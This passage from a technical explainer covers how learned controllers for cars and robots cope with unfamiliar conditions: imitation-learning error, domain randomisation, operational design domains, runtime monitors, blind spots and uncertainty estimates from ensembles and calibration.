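Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system may be unstable without control, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings will have exponentially growing error in some cases. But they show that plain behaviour cloning works if the recordings are spread out enough around the usual path. These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that error grows exponentially in an ordinary driving task. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) reports that, in plasma control, error grows exponentially under behaviour cloning but at most polynomially under training like DAgger's.

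An easy way to make the recordings cover more situations is to disturb the expert. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse a procedure that adds random noise to the expert's commands before the machine carries them out, but records the commands the expert intended. In the car, a small random nudge to the steering would push it off centre, and the recording would show how the driver brings it back. The method needs only one round of data collection and never requires a half-trained policy to drive. The engineers should keep some undisturbed recordings, because Zhang and colleagues prove that training on disturbed ones alone can leave a lasting error.

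Their other remedy is action chunking, which most large robot policies now use. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before taking another observation. If the system is stable without feedback, as a robot arm with its own position controller often is, long enough chunks prevent the exponential growth. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that using old observations can explain much of the benefit. They built policies that choose a new action at every step, using an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated household tasks, these delayed policies succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for chunking and 69 per cent for a policy using the current observation.

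Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations can work better than current ones because the robot had strayed less when it made them, so they resemble the training data more closely. In their worst case, ignoring constants, an error over 20 steps can grow by a factor of about a million with current observations and about 120 with a delay of 10 steps. However, delay did not fully explain the advantage of chunking. On a task that requires hanging up a tool, chunking succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts and the delayed policy in 52 per cent. Such delays would also be dangerous in a fast-moving car.

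Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors shrink on their own. He added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation for 24 steps. By his criteria, the deviation clearly shrank at no more than 5.5 per cent of the states in any set of recordings. At most states, it neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank. Letting the policy observe the state again and replan seldom turned a growing error into a shrinking one.

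The share of states with growing errors depends heavily on the number of steps measured. In the demonstrations of a lifting task, it was 21 per cent over 24 steps but 70 per cent over the first 8, because the deviations grew quickly and then levelled off. A single independent researcher did this work, entirely in simulation. The results cast more doubt on stability as the explanation for chunking than on chunking itself, which works well in practice. Goyal suggests training policies explicitly on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them.

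### Training on more varied conditions

Engineers can try to prepare a controller for different conditions by training it on more varied ones, which is easy in simulation. In a method called domain randomisation, the program draws new values for quantities such as friction, lighting, camera position and sensor bias at the start of each episode, and training minimises the average loss over all the draws.

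In the one-number example from the previous section, the controller estimated the car's position in its lane by multiplying a reading by a fixed factor, and the best factor depended on the noise variance. If training draws variances of 0.25 and 1 equally often, the best single factor is 1 / (1 + 0.625), or about 0.62.

| Training | Error at noise variance 0.25 | Error at noise variance 1 | Error at noise variance 4 |
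|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.25 only (factor 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| Variances 0.25 and 1 (factor 0.62) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.66 |
| Best factor for each variance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The broader training raises the error by 0.04 with the good sensor and lowers it by 0.15 with the worse one, which is worthwhile if both are common. It even lowers the error at a variance of 4, which was absent from training. But the error there is still 1.66, whereas ignoring the sensor would give an error of 1, and nothing in the controller's output would reveal this.

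Some training conditions can make a policy much more cautious. Suppose the training includes fog in which the car's camera detects vehicles only at 20 metres, and the policy cannot tell this fog from clear air. With the reaction time and brakes given earlier, the car can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 13 metres per second (46 kilometres an hour) or less. A policy that had to avoid every collision could therefore drive no faster than that, even in sunshine. One trained to minimise average loss might drive faster and accept some collisions in fog, depending on how often fog occurred in training and how heavily the engineers penalised a collision. The fog frequency and the collision penalty are also assumptions, and training builds them into the weights as it does the noise level.

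Large robot policies provide a larger-scale test of the reply, since their developers train them on recordings from many robots and places. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that had received further training on the simulated tasks in question. It succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image. The starting positions, physics and definition of success were the same in both cases. The viewpoint can also matter, as in the *RoboSeed* tests described earlier.

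Mahato and Ren also rescaled the colours of the images, a crude substitute for a change of lighting, and report no failures in 100 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on unaltered images, so it is weak evidence that OpenVLA tolerates new lighting. All their runs covered five tasks with one random seed, but the drop of 40 percentage points under the rectangle is too large to dismiss. It shows that a broadly trained policy can still be sensitive to a simple change in its images.

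### Inferring the conditions from recent experience

Much of the caution in the fog example comes from using one speed in all conditions. A policy with memory can do better if its recent readings contain evidence about the conditions. In the lane example, the readings have a variance of 1.25 with the good sensor and 2 with the worse one. After enough readings, a controller could tell which sensor it has and use a factor of 0.8 for the good one or 0.5 for the worse one, which would reduce its error to the values in the bottom row of the table.

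Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a four-legged robot, is an influential system of this type. They first trained a walking policy in a simulator with varied conditions and gave it a compressed description of factors such as ground friction, the robot's load and motor strength. A real robot cannot measure these factors directly, so they then trained a second network to estimate the description from the robot's recent movements and commands. If a foot slides further than the command should have moved it, for instance, the ground is probably slippery. The second network keeps updating its estimate as the robot walks, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

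Such inference works only if different conditions produce distinguishable readings. Suppose the lane sensor is still good but gusts of wind have raised the variance of the car's true position from 1 to 1.75. The readings again have a variance of 2, exactly as with the worse sensor. The best factor is now 0.875, but a controller that uses only the variance would choose 0.5 and give accurate readings too little weight. The way the readings change over time may distinguish the two cases, because a car moves smoothly while sensor noise jumps from one reading to the next. But the policy will learn to use that evidence only if its training included both gusts and bad sensors.

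A condition that the simulator never varied is harder to handle. If a leg joint comes loose, a network trained to estimate friction, load and motor strength will still estimate only those quantities. The resulting behaviour may happen to suit a loose joint, but the training does not ensure that it will.

Memory also makes learning from demonstrations harder. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on the full observation history usually perform very poorly in behaviour cloning. They believe the cause is too little data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Memory did help Pei and colleagues' robot hand, as described earlier, so the difficulty depends on the training method and the amount of experience available.

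### Repairing a policy while it runs

Rapid Motor Adaptation changes its estimate of the conditions during use. Lemmel and colleagues go further and change the controller's weights, without an expert to supply the right actions. Their controller is an ensemble, a group of recurrent networks that each propose an action. Each network receives a different random subset of the sensor readings, which is called random observation masking. If one sensor fails, only the networks that use it receive wrong values.

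Each network proposes an action together with a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The controller combines the proposals one after another, with a gain like that of the Kalman filter, so that a proposal with a small variance has more influence. The combined action then serves as the correct answer from which every network learns. The weight of this lesson is 1 − k², where

k = (combined variance) / (combined variance + the network's variance)

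A network whose variance is nine times the combined variance has k = 0.1 and a weight of 0.99, while one with a quarter of the combined variance has k = 0.8 and a weight of 0.36. The confident networks therefore change less. Training a recurrent network usually requires storing a sequence and working back through it, but Lemmel and colleagues use an approximation that allows an update after every step.

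They pretrained the ensembles on 50 recordings of an expert policy and then tested three changes in the sensors of simulated walking robots. The first was the constant offset in one leg angle described earlier. Ensembles whose networks received 50 or 70 per cent of the readings recovered almost their original performance over 100 episodes of further learning. An ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. Recovery therefore required both masking, which left some networks with usable readings, and learning, which moved the other networks towards those.

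In the second test, the reading for another leg angle was stuck at zero. Learning improved the robot's performance significantly, but Lemmel and colleagues claim recovery only "to some extent". In the third test, random noise in two of a two-legged runner's readings grew steadily, with no resets. With learning, the ensemble ran significantly further before it collapsed than it did without.

The self-repair results do not show that repair during use is better than wider training beforehand. The baselines were ensembles without masking and ensembles without learning, and did not include a policy trained with domain randomisation over sensor offsets and failures. Lemmel and colleagues compare a version of their method with EnsembleDAgger, a DAgger variant that uses disagreement within an ensemble, and the better of their two networks does about as well as EnsembleDAgger. However, that comparison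 concerns learning from an expert and involves no sensor faults.

The recovery also took time. A simulated robot can fall in many episodes while it learns, but a car in fog may have only a few seconds to adapt. The method also relies on some networks still being right and on the others outputting a high variance. If every network depends on the same camera, fog degrades all their inputs together. They may then all output the same wrong action, and the learning would reinforce it. Lemmel and colleagues say they have not tested the method with several sensors corrupted at once or on a physical robot.

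### Conditions missing from both training and tests

Training on a wider range of conditions is still worthwhile because it reduces the damage from conditions that engineers anticipated, and sometimes from more extreme versions of them. It is hard to know where the benefit ends, since engineers often test a policy in the same simulator they trained it in.

If a policy completes 3,000 randomised test episodes without a failure, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such episodes. This figure applies only to the conditions that the simulator produces, in the same proportions. If the simulator doesn't include smoke from a burning field, a policy that copes with smoke would get the same score as one that drives into the vehicle ahead. Adding smoke to the simulator would reveal the difference, but only if someone thinks to add it. Recordings from real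 traffic can include conditions that no engineer thought of, though Young's result implies that a network learns slowly about the rare ones.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the machine's dynamics may change in any way. For safety, its method lets the policy abstain partway through a task instead of requiring an action in every state. The method still needs recordings from the new conditions, but nobody has to label them with the right actions.

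## Why is it hard to state the conditions in which a controller may be used?

Engineers cannot train a controller for every condition, so manufacturers also limit the conditions in which it may operate. These stated limits form the operational design domain (ODD). A hypothetical ODD for the car with the forward camera might allow driving on motorways in daylight, at up to 25 metres per second, when visibility is at least 150 metres.

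The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a given system or feature is "specifically designed to function". Its examples are limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The standard grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system needs no human backup inside its ODD, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

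BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, provides a taxonomy with three main branches: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather, airborne particles and lighting; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, uses the same three branches. An engineer states what the system allows under each branch.

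The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the idea for aircraft. Its definition, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), is close to SAE's but applies to an "AI/ML constituent". The limits therefore apply to the learned part as well as to the aircraft.

All these definitions describe what the designers intended, so a system may be unsafe in some conditions inside its ODD and safe in some outside it. Dario and colleagues note that performance may drop outside the ODD without any safety problem. Some researchers instead define the ODD by safety. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, for example, defines it as the conditions in which using the learned components does not endanger the system. Under this definition, a manufacturer has to discover its car's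 ODD and cannot just write down its intentions.

### Four difficulties with a list

A list of conditions may omit something that matters. PAS 1883 has entries for fog, dust and smoke, but the car's network might fail because a polished tanker reflects the sky, which is not an obvious condition to list. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained there will keep driving near an ambulance when it should pull over. Designers who forgot to simulate ambulances would probably also forget to exclude them from the ODD.

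Engineers also have to decide whether to let the car drive in conditions that are missing from the list. If they do, it may encounter circumstances that nobody considered. If they don't, it may hardly drive at all, because every real road has some feature that the list lacks.

Conditions also interact. The simplest kind of ODD gives each quantity its own permitted range, independent of the others. But the distance at which the car must detect a stationary vehicle depends on both its speed and the road surface. With the reaction time and braking figures used earlier, it needs at least the following detection range to stop in time:

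| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | 26 m | 45 m |
| 25 metres per second | 65 m | 117 m |

If the ODD allows both speeds and both surfaces, a single minimum detection range has to be 117 metres. This forbids driving slowly on a dry road with a detection range of 50 metres, even though that is safe. A minimum of 65 metres would permit driving fast on a wet road with too little range to stop. Engineers can write a joint rule here because they have a formula for stopping distance, but they have none for the combined effect of low sun, drizzle and worn lane markings on a neural network. Testing every combination is also impractical, since ten conditions with four levels each make about a million combinations.

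The boundary also depends on what the controller can do. Suppose a software update extends the car's detection range in a certain fog from 50 to 80 metres. On a dry road, the car can now drive safely at 25 metres per second in that fog, although neither the weather nor the road has changed. Retraining can also make a network worse in some conditions, so engineers have to find the boundary again after each update. Dario and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the inputs on which a given model is accurate enough. They point out that a model may handle some inputs that differ from its training data and fail on others that resemble it, so the training data does not mark the boundary.

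Finally, the car may be unable to measure the quantities in the list. It cannot easily measure how slippery a road is until its tyres begin to slip. Visibility is also difficult, because meteorologists define it as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95 per cent of its strength, while the car needs a measure of how far away its own network can detect a vehicle. Large airports have instruments beside the runway that measure visual range, and air traffic control can pass the values to pilots, but most roads have nothing similar.

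### Learning without a full specification

A deeper problem is that, according to Dario and colleagues, engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain in which the system will work. If they could describe every way a runway may look from the air, they might be able to write the detection program by hand.

A useful ODD is still possible despite this argument, because it can be easier to say when a task is manageable than how to do it. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a runway, but an engineer can require daylight, a certain distance and an approach from a certain angle. Dario and colleagues accept that engineers can set such limits on position, speed and weather for the whole system. But the learned component receives images, and a limit on weather does not translate directly into a limit on images. Two images taken in the same light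 fog may differ greatly in contrast, depending on the position of the sun.

Some researchers have tried to connect the two levels. In a project that Dario and colleagues describe, Cappi and colleagues started with an ODD for a system that finds the runway during landing. They used the geometry of the camera to convert limits on the aircraft's position into limits on where and how the runway appears in the image, and added visual concepts that people use to recognise a runway. They then checked whether a dataset of runway images represented the resulting domain. The approach suits runways, which are flat rectangles with standard markings, but road traffic is much less regular.

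*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, found that engineers struggle to identify suitable conditions for a monitor to check. Four interviewees described their model as a black box whose internal states they could not access. Engineers usually predict how a conventional system will fail by dividing it into parts and analysing each one, but they could not do this with these models.

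### Four ways to represent a condition

Even a single well-chosen condition needs a representation that accounts for sensor error. Suppose the car's ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, and the car now has a visibility sensor. The sensor reads 170 metres, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 metres.

The simplest way to represent the conditions is a yes-or-no rule. If the sensor reading must be above 150 and it is 170, the car may drive. The rule is easy to test and to explain to a regulator, but it doesn't account for error in the reading.

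A probability takes the error into account. If every visibility was equally likely before the reading (a flat prior), the chance that the true value is below 150 metres is

Φ((150 − 170) / 30) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 0.25

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain point. There is therefore about a 25 per cent chance that the car is outside its ODD. To keep this chance below 5 per cent, the car needs a reading of about

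150 + 1.645 × 30 ≈ 199 metres

The stricter threshold excludes some acceptable conditions. If the true visibility is 180 metres, the car should be allowed to drive, but only about 26 per cent of readings will exceed 199 metres. A more accurate sensor would exclude fewer acceptable conditions. If its standard deviation were 15 metres, the threshold would fall to about 175 metres, and about 64 per cent of readings would pass.

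The 25 per cent also depends on the flat prior. Suppose the car is in a valley where morning visibility follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 metres and a standard deviation of 40. The same reading of 170 metres then means there is a 59 per cent chance that the car is outside the ODD. On an open plain with a mean of 300 metres and a standard deviation of 60, the chance is only 4 per cent. Calculating the probability therefore requires an assumption about the usual weather, which may be wrong in a new place.

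A fuzzy degree of membership deals with a different problem, which is that conditions barely differ between 149 and 151 metres of visibility. Engineers might treat visibility below 100 metres as unacceptable and visibility above 200 metres as fully acceptable, with the degree rising evenly from 0 to 1 in between. At 170 metres the degree is 0.7. This is different from the 75 per cent chance of being inside the ODD. If the car measured visibility perfectly, the probability would become 0 or 1, but the degree at 170 metres would still be 0.7.

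Graded membership is convenient when the response can be graded too, for instance if the car slows down as the degree falls. But somebody has to choose the curve that assigns the degrees, and the choice is hard to test because no observed frequency corresponds to a degree of 0.7. The usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lower of two degrees, so if visibility scores 0.7 and road grip scores 0.6, the combination scores 0.6, even if the two problems together are much worse than either alone.

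The remaining option is to keep a set of possible values. If the engineers assume that the error never exceeds 60 metres, a reading of 170 metres means that visibility is between 110 and 230 metres. Some of these values satisfy the rule and others do not, so the answer is "undecided". The car can confirm that the rule is satisfied only when the reading is at least 210 metres.

| Representation | Answer at a reading of 170 m | What engineers must supply |
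|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rule | Allowed | A threshold |
| Probability | 75% chance of being allowed | A threshold, an error distribution and a prior |
| Fuzzy membership | 0.7 | A membership curve |
| Set of possible values | Undecided | A threshold and a limit on the error |

A set needs no prior and supports strict proofs, but it relies on a limit on the error. With the bell curve in this example, about 5 per cent of errors exceed 60 metres, and a proof that assumes no error exceeds that distance does not cover them.

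### Rewriting a rule for an imprecise sensor

If engineers do have a limit on the error, they can adapt a controller's rules automatically. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a method on a swimming pool whose temperature must stay between 30 and 40°C. The original controller's rules are to heat the water below 30°C, cool it above 40°C, and otherwise make only changes that keep it in range.

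The first step adds the sensor error to the model. The program now has separate true and perceived temperatures, which can differ by up to 3 degrees, and the controller chooses its rule based on the perceived one. This makes the controller unsafe. If the water is at 32 degrees and the sensor reads 29, the controller may add 11 degrees to reach a perceived 40, which raises the true temperature to 43.

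Next, the program takes every true temperature that each reading could represent and searches for an action that all the applicable rules permit. At a reading of 29, the water may be anywhere from 26 to 32 degrees. From 26 to just below 30 degrees, the heating rule applies and a rise of 4 to 10 degrees is safe. From 30 to 32 degrees, the other rule applies and a rise of up to 8 degrees is safe. A rise of 4 to 8 degrees satisfies both, so the controller can act safely whichever rule applies.

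Sometimes no such action exists. Kobayashi and colleagues also examine an energy-saving pool controller that may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already in range. If the error is 2 degrees and the sensor reads 28, the water is between 26 and 30 degrees. At 26 it needs at least 4 degrees of heating, and at 30 the energy-saving rule allows at most 4, so only a 4-degree increase works. With any larger error, no action works. The program can then drop the energy-saving rule in doubtful cases and require only that the water ends up in range, which works for errors of up to 5 degrees. Beyond that, the possible temperatures span more than 10 degrees, and no single change can bring them all into a range 10 degrees wide.

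The method therefore also gives the largest error that a set of rules can tolerate. As eeNews Europe points out, developers can use this figure to choose a sensor from a catalogue. However, the number of cases can grow quickly, because n rules can apply in up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Three rules give up to 7 combinations and ten give up to 1,023, although the program removes those that cannot occur. The method also works only with discrete steps and does not use probabilities.

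For a camera in fog, the main obstacle is stating the error limit. The error depends on whether there is fog, so the engineers need to know the operating conditions before they can state the limit. But the rule they want to rewrite is supposed to determine whether those conditions are acceptable. They can avoid this circularity by using the worst error in any weather, although the resulting rule seldom allows the car to drive.

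### Separate conditions for starting and stopping

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards, has a related way to attach conditions to a skill. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh define an "option" as a policy with two conditions. The initiation set contains the states in which the policy may start. The termination condition gives the probability that the policy stops in each state.

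For the car, "drive on the motorway" could be an option that may start when the car is in lane and visibility is good, and ends at the exit or when visibility becomes too poor. Separate conditions for starting and stopping help when the sensor is noisy. Suppose the threshold for both is 199 metres and the true visibility is also 199 metres. About half of the readings will fall on each side of the threshold, so the car will keep switching the controller on and off. If the controller starts only at 230 metres or more and stops below 199, it will switch less often.

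Sutton, Precup and Singh designed their framework to help a machine plan with skills that last many steps, not as a safety method. The framework does not specify where the initiation set comes from, and one option is to learn it. In skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, a program records the states from which a policy did and did not reach its goal, then trains a classifier to separate them. This bases the boundary on where the policy has succeeded, so nobody has to guess it in advance.

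However, the labels go out of date as the policy changes. If an early version fails in light rain, the classifier may exclude light rain, and the policy will never run in it. A later version might cope well, but the program will have no data on this unless it sometimes tries the policy outside the current set. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator but may be dangerous on a road. An initiation set is also defined over states, which the car does not observe directly.

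### Learning a condition that the car can check

Hazem Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues address the measurement problem with monitorable ODDs, which express the boundary only in quantities that the system can observe while it runs. The car might not be able to measure visibility, for example, but it can calculate the contrast of its image and the distance to the furthest lane marking it detects. A learned condition can combine such quantities over time. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

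Engineers begin with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum distance from the centre of the lane, and choose the observations that the monitor may use. A simulator then runs the vehicle in many conditions and records these observations and whether the vehicle violated the requirement. A learning program fits a monitor to the recordings. This program treats the driving system as a black box, so nobody has to inspect the neural network's weights.

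In the next stage, conformance testing, the engineers run new simulations and compare the monitor's predictions with what happens. Each disagreement, whether a missed hazard or an unnecessary warning, is a counterexample. The engineers add these to the training data and fit the monitor again, and they repeat this until the monitor is accurate enough.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, about 18,400 independent simulations are enough to estimate a finished monitor's error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. A low error rate can still be misleading. If only 1 per cent of the simulations are dangerous, a monitor that never gives a warning is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so the engineers should count missed hazards separately.

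In one version of the group's automated driving case study, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a car had strayed from its intended path. The network had learned from 99,000 images, all from a restricted range of weather and times of day. This restriction makes the test sensible, because it gives the engineers some idea of where the network should begin to fail, which they can compare with the boundary the monitor learns. But the test is much less demanding than a search for an unknown weakness, and its result also depends on which conditions the simulator includes.

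A monitor has noisy observations too, and different situations can produce the same ones. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the example of an aircraft that is about to land while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor receives uncertain output from a perception system and has to estimate the risk of a collision. Torfah proposes that it should give a warning when

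Σ P(history) × P(observations | history) × risk(history) > threshold

The sum covers every course of events that could have produced the observations. Dividing it by the overall probability of the observations would give the average risk in situations where those observations occur.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a stationary lorry ahead, the car's network misses 5 per cent of lorries, and an undetected lorry always leads to a collision. If the network reports nothing, the lorry contributes 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0005 to the sum, and an empty road contributes nothing. With a threshold of 0.001, the monitor gives no warning. If the network misses 20 per cent of lorries, the sum is 0.002 and the monitor should give a warning. Engineers often know a miss rate only roughly, so Torfah also considers models that use intervals instead of single probabilities. If the rate could be anywhere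 from 5 to 20 per cent, a conservative monitor has to use 20 per cent.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same

Learning cannot produce a good boundary between safe and unsafe conditions if the observations lack the information needed to tell them apart. Suppose a safe state and an unsafe state produce exactly the same observations. Any rule based on those observations must either allow the controller in both states or forbid it in both. This is true whether the rule is written by hand, based on a probability or computed by a neural network. If 1 in 500 of the situations that produce a certain observation is unsafe, the engineers can either accept the unsafe situation or give up using the controller in the 499 safe ones.

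Ramakrishnan and colleagues study this problem, and call what the controller perceives a blind spot if its chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to it. In the ambulance example, the controller perceives only "vehicle nearby" and keeps driving, which is right for most vehicles but wrong for an ambulance. "Vehicle nearby" is therefore a blind spot even when the vehicle is not an ambulance.

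A long series of acceptable actions therefore does not rule out a blind spot, although a single unacceptable action proves that there is one. If 2 per cent of the situations that produce the same observation are unsafe, 50 random checks have a 36 per cent chance of finding no problem.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second model to predict a controller's blind spots and tested it on two simple games. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, the player has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the controller cannot detect the material. When the model predicted a blind spot, the controller took the right action from a simulated expert. In one set of tests, the controller scored −316 without the expert and 13 when it used the expert every time. With a blind-spot model trained on the expert's corrections, it used the expert 14 per cent of the time and scored −125.

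The source of the training data mattered a great deal. When the model learned from the expert's own flights, with a review of the moments where the controller would have acted differently, the controller requested help only 5 per cent of the time and scored −373, which is worse than with no help. The expert had flown low near the copper pipes, so the recordings did not cover the dangerous high flight that the controller later chose. As with behaviour cloning, good demonstrations included too few of the situations that follow a mistake.

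Even the successful model could not distinguish copper from steel, so it requested help with every observation it identified as possibly dangerous, including those where the pipe was steel. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also assume that blind spots are related to something the controller can perceive. For example, an ambulance may be larger than most cars, even if the controller has no category for ambulances. Without such a relation, the second model has nothing to learn from.

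Some blind spots are easier to remove because the sensors record the relevant feature but the controller has learned to ignore it. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding such features in recordings of people. The method fits a simple model to a person's actions, identifies the features that help to predict them, and discards those that add nothing to what the controller already uses. A general detector of unusual inputs would be less precise, since it might react to trees of a new colour, which are irrelevant to driving. The method can find only features that affected what the person did, so recordings in which the person never met an ambulance would not show that ambulances matter.

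If the information is missing altogether, engineers can add another sensor, use a longer series of observations, or obtain data from outside the car. They can also change the action so that the distinction no longer matters. In fog that limits the camera to 50 metres, an empty road and a road with a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead produce the same image. At 25 metres per second, driving on is safe only if the road is empty. At 15 metres per second, the car can wait until it detects the lorry and still stop in time, even on a wet road. Similarly, the pool controller could raise the temperature by 4 to 8 degrees without knowing which of its rules applied.

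## Can a controller estimate its own uncertainty?

An operational design domain (ODD) sets limits for whole stretches of driving, but a controller's accuracy can change from one image to the next. Many researchers therefore want the controller to output an uncertainty with each estimate, so that the car can leave more room when the uncertainty is large.

A single network can do part of this. Engineers give it two outputs, an estimate m of the gap ahead and a variance s, and train it to minimise the average of

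ln s + (true gap − m)² / s

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. For a group of images that the network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when the variance s equals the average squared error on that group. If errors in clear weather are typically about 2 metres, the network learns to output a variance of about 4 square metres. Footage without fog does not train the network to output a larger variance in fog.

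### Five networks instead of one

The self-repairing robot controller described earlier used an ensemble of networks. In the most common type, the deep ensemble, engineers train every network on the same data but start each from different random weights. Each network fits the training examples in a slightly different way, so the networks may disagree about an unfamiliar image.

Suppose five networks estimate the gap as 48, 50, 52, 49 and 51 metres, each with a variance of 4. The mean is 50, and the average squared distance of the estimates from it is (4 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 2. The variance of the combined prediction is

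average of the variances + variance of the estimates = 4 + 2 = 6

which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 metres. Engineers usually read the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) uses a similar split for classifiers.

Now the car enters fog, and the networks estimate the gap at 60, 61, 59, 60 and 60 metres. Each still outputs a variance of 4, and their disagreement adds only 0.4, so the total variance is 4.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.1 metres. But the true gap is 40 metres. The error of 20 metres is more than nine standard deviations, which would almost never happen if the estimated variance were right.

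This can happen because all five networks learned from the same footage. In clear weather, distant objects have less contrast than near ones, so each network may have learned to treat low contrast as a sign of distance. Fog lowers the contrast of a near lorry, and all the networks then overestimate the gap. Each network's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and disagreement measures only the individual part. Adding more networks does not reduce the shared part, just as averaging more readings does not remove a sensor's bias. Agreement between the networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

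Networks that also share weights may disagree even less. BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources by having its members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found almost no disagreement between its members on small photographs, even under the strongest distortions tested. However, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that its calibration under shift matched that of a deep ensemble on tables of numbers.

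### Gaussian processes and dropout

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Suppose the output has a variance of 100 everywhere before training. After training on one example whose output is known exactly, the variance at a new input is 100 × (1 − r²), where r is the assumed correlation between the outputs at the two inputs. The variance falls to 19 for a close neighbour with r = 0.9 and stays at 100 for an unrelated input with r = 0.

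A Gaussian process gives high uncertainty for inputs far from its training data, so one trained on clear images could detect fog, provided that it measures foggy images as far from clear ones. Distances between raw images mean little, so engineers often apply the Gaussian process to features extracted by a neural network. The network may map a foggy road and a clear, empty one to nearly the same features, in which case the Gaussian process gives low uncertainty for both. Spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights, helps to keep the features of such inputs distinct. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of this kind on artificial tasks with known uncertainty. Estimates from the method with spectral normalisation had a correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty,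 compared with 0.38 for the other method. The methods also differed in other ways, but adding spectral normalisation to four further networks improved their estimates too.

Dropout is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing network. Engineers often switch off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any one part. In Monte Carlo dropout, they also do this when the network is in use. The controller processes the same image several times with different parts switched off, and the spread of its answers is the uncertainty estimate. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work that treats both dropout and deep ensembles as simple approximations to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Since dropout produces variants of one trained network, it shares the ensemble's weakness in fog.

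### Calibration when the images change

Researchers usually test stated probabilities with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated probability, measure the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. If 600 predictions have an average stated probability of 90 per cent and 80 per cent of them are correct, while another 400 have an average of 60 per cent and 60 per cent of them are correct, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

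Probabilities can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 1 image in 100 contains a stationary vehicle, software that reports a 1 per cent chance for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its output does not help the car distinguish images that contain a stationary vehicle from those that don't.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an influential early study. Among other tests, they distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion got stronger. Deep ensembles held up best overall, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the advantage did not come from size alone.

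Temperature scaling, a popular correction, did less well in their tests. It divides a network's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and engineers choose the constant using data like the training data. The correction worked well on such data but much less well under strong distortion. In a test on online advertising, the probabilities under shift were worse with the correction than without it.

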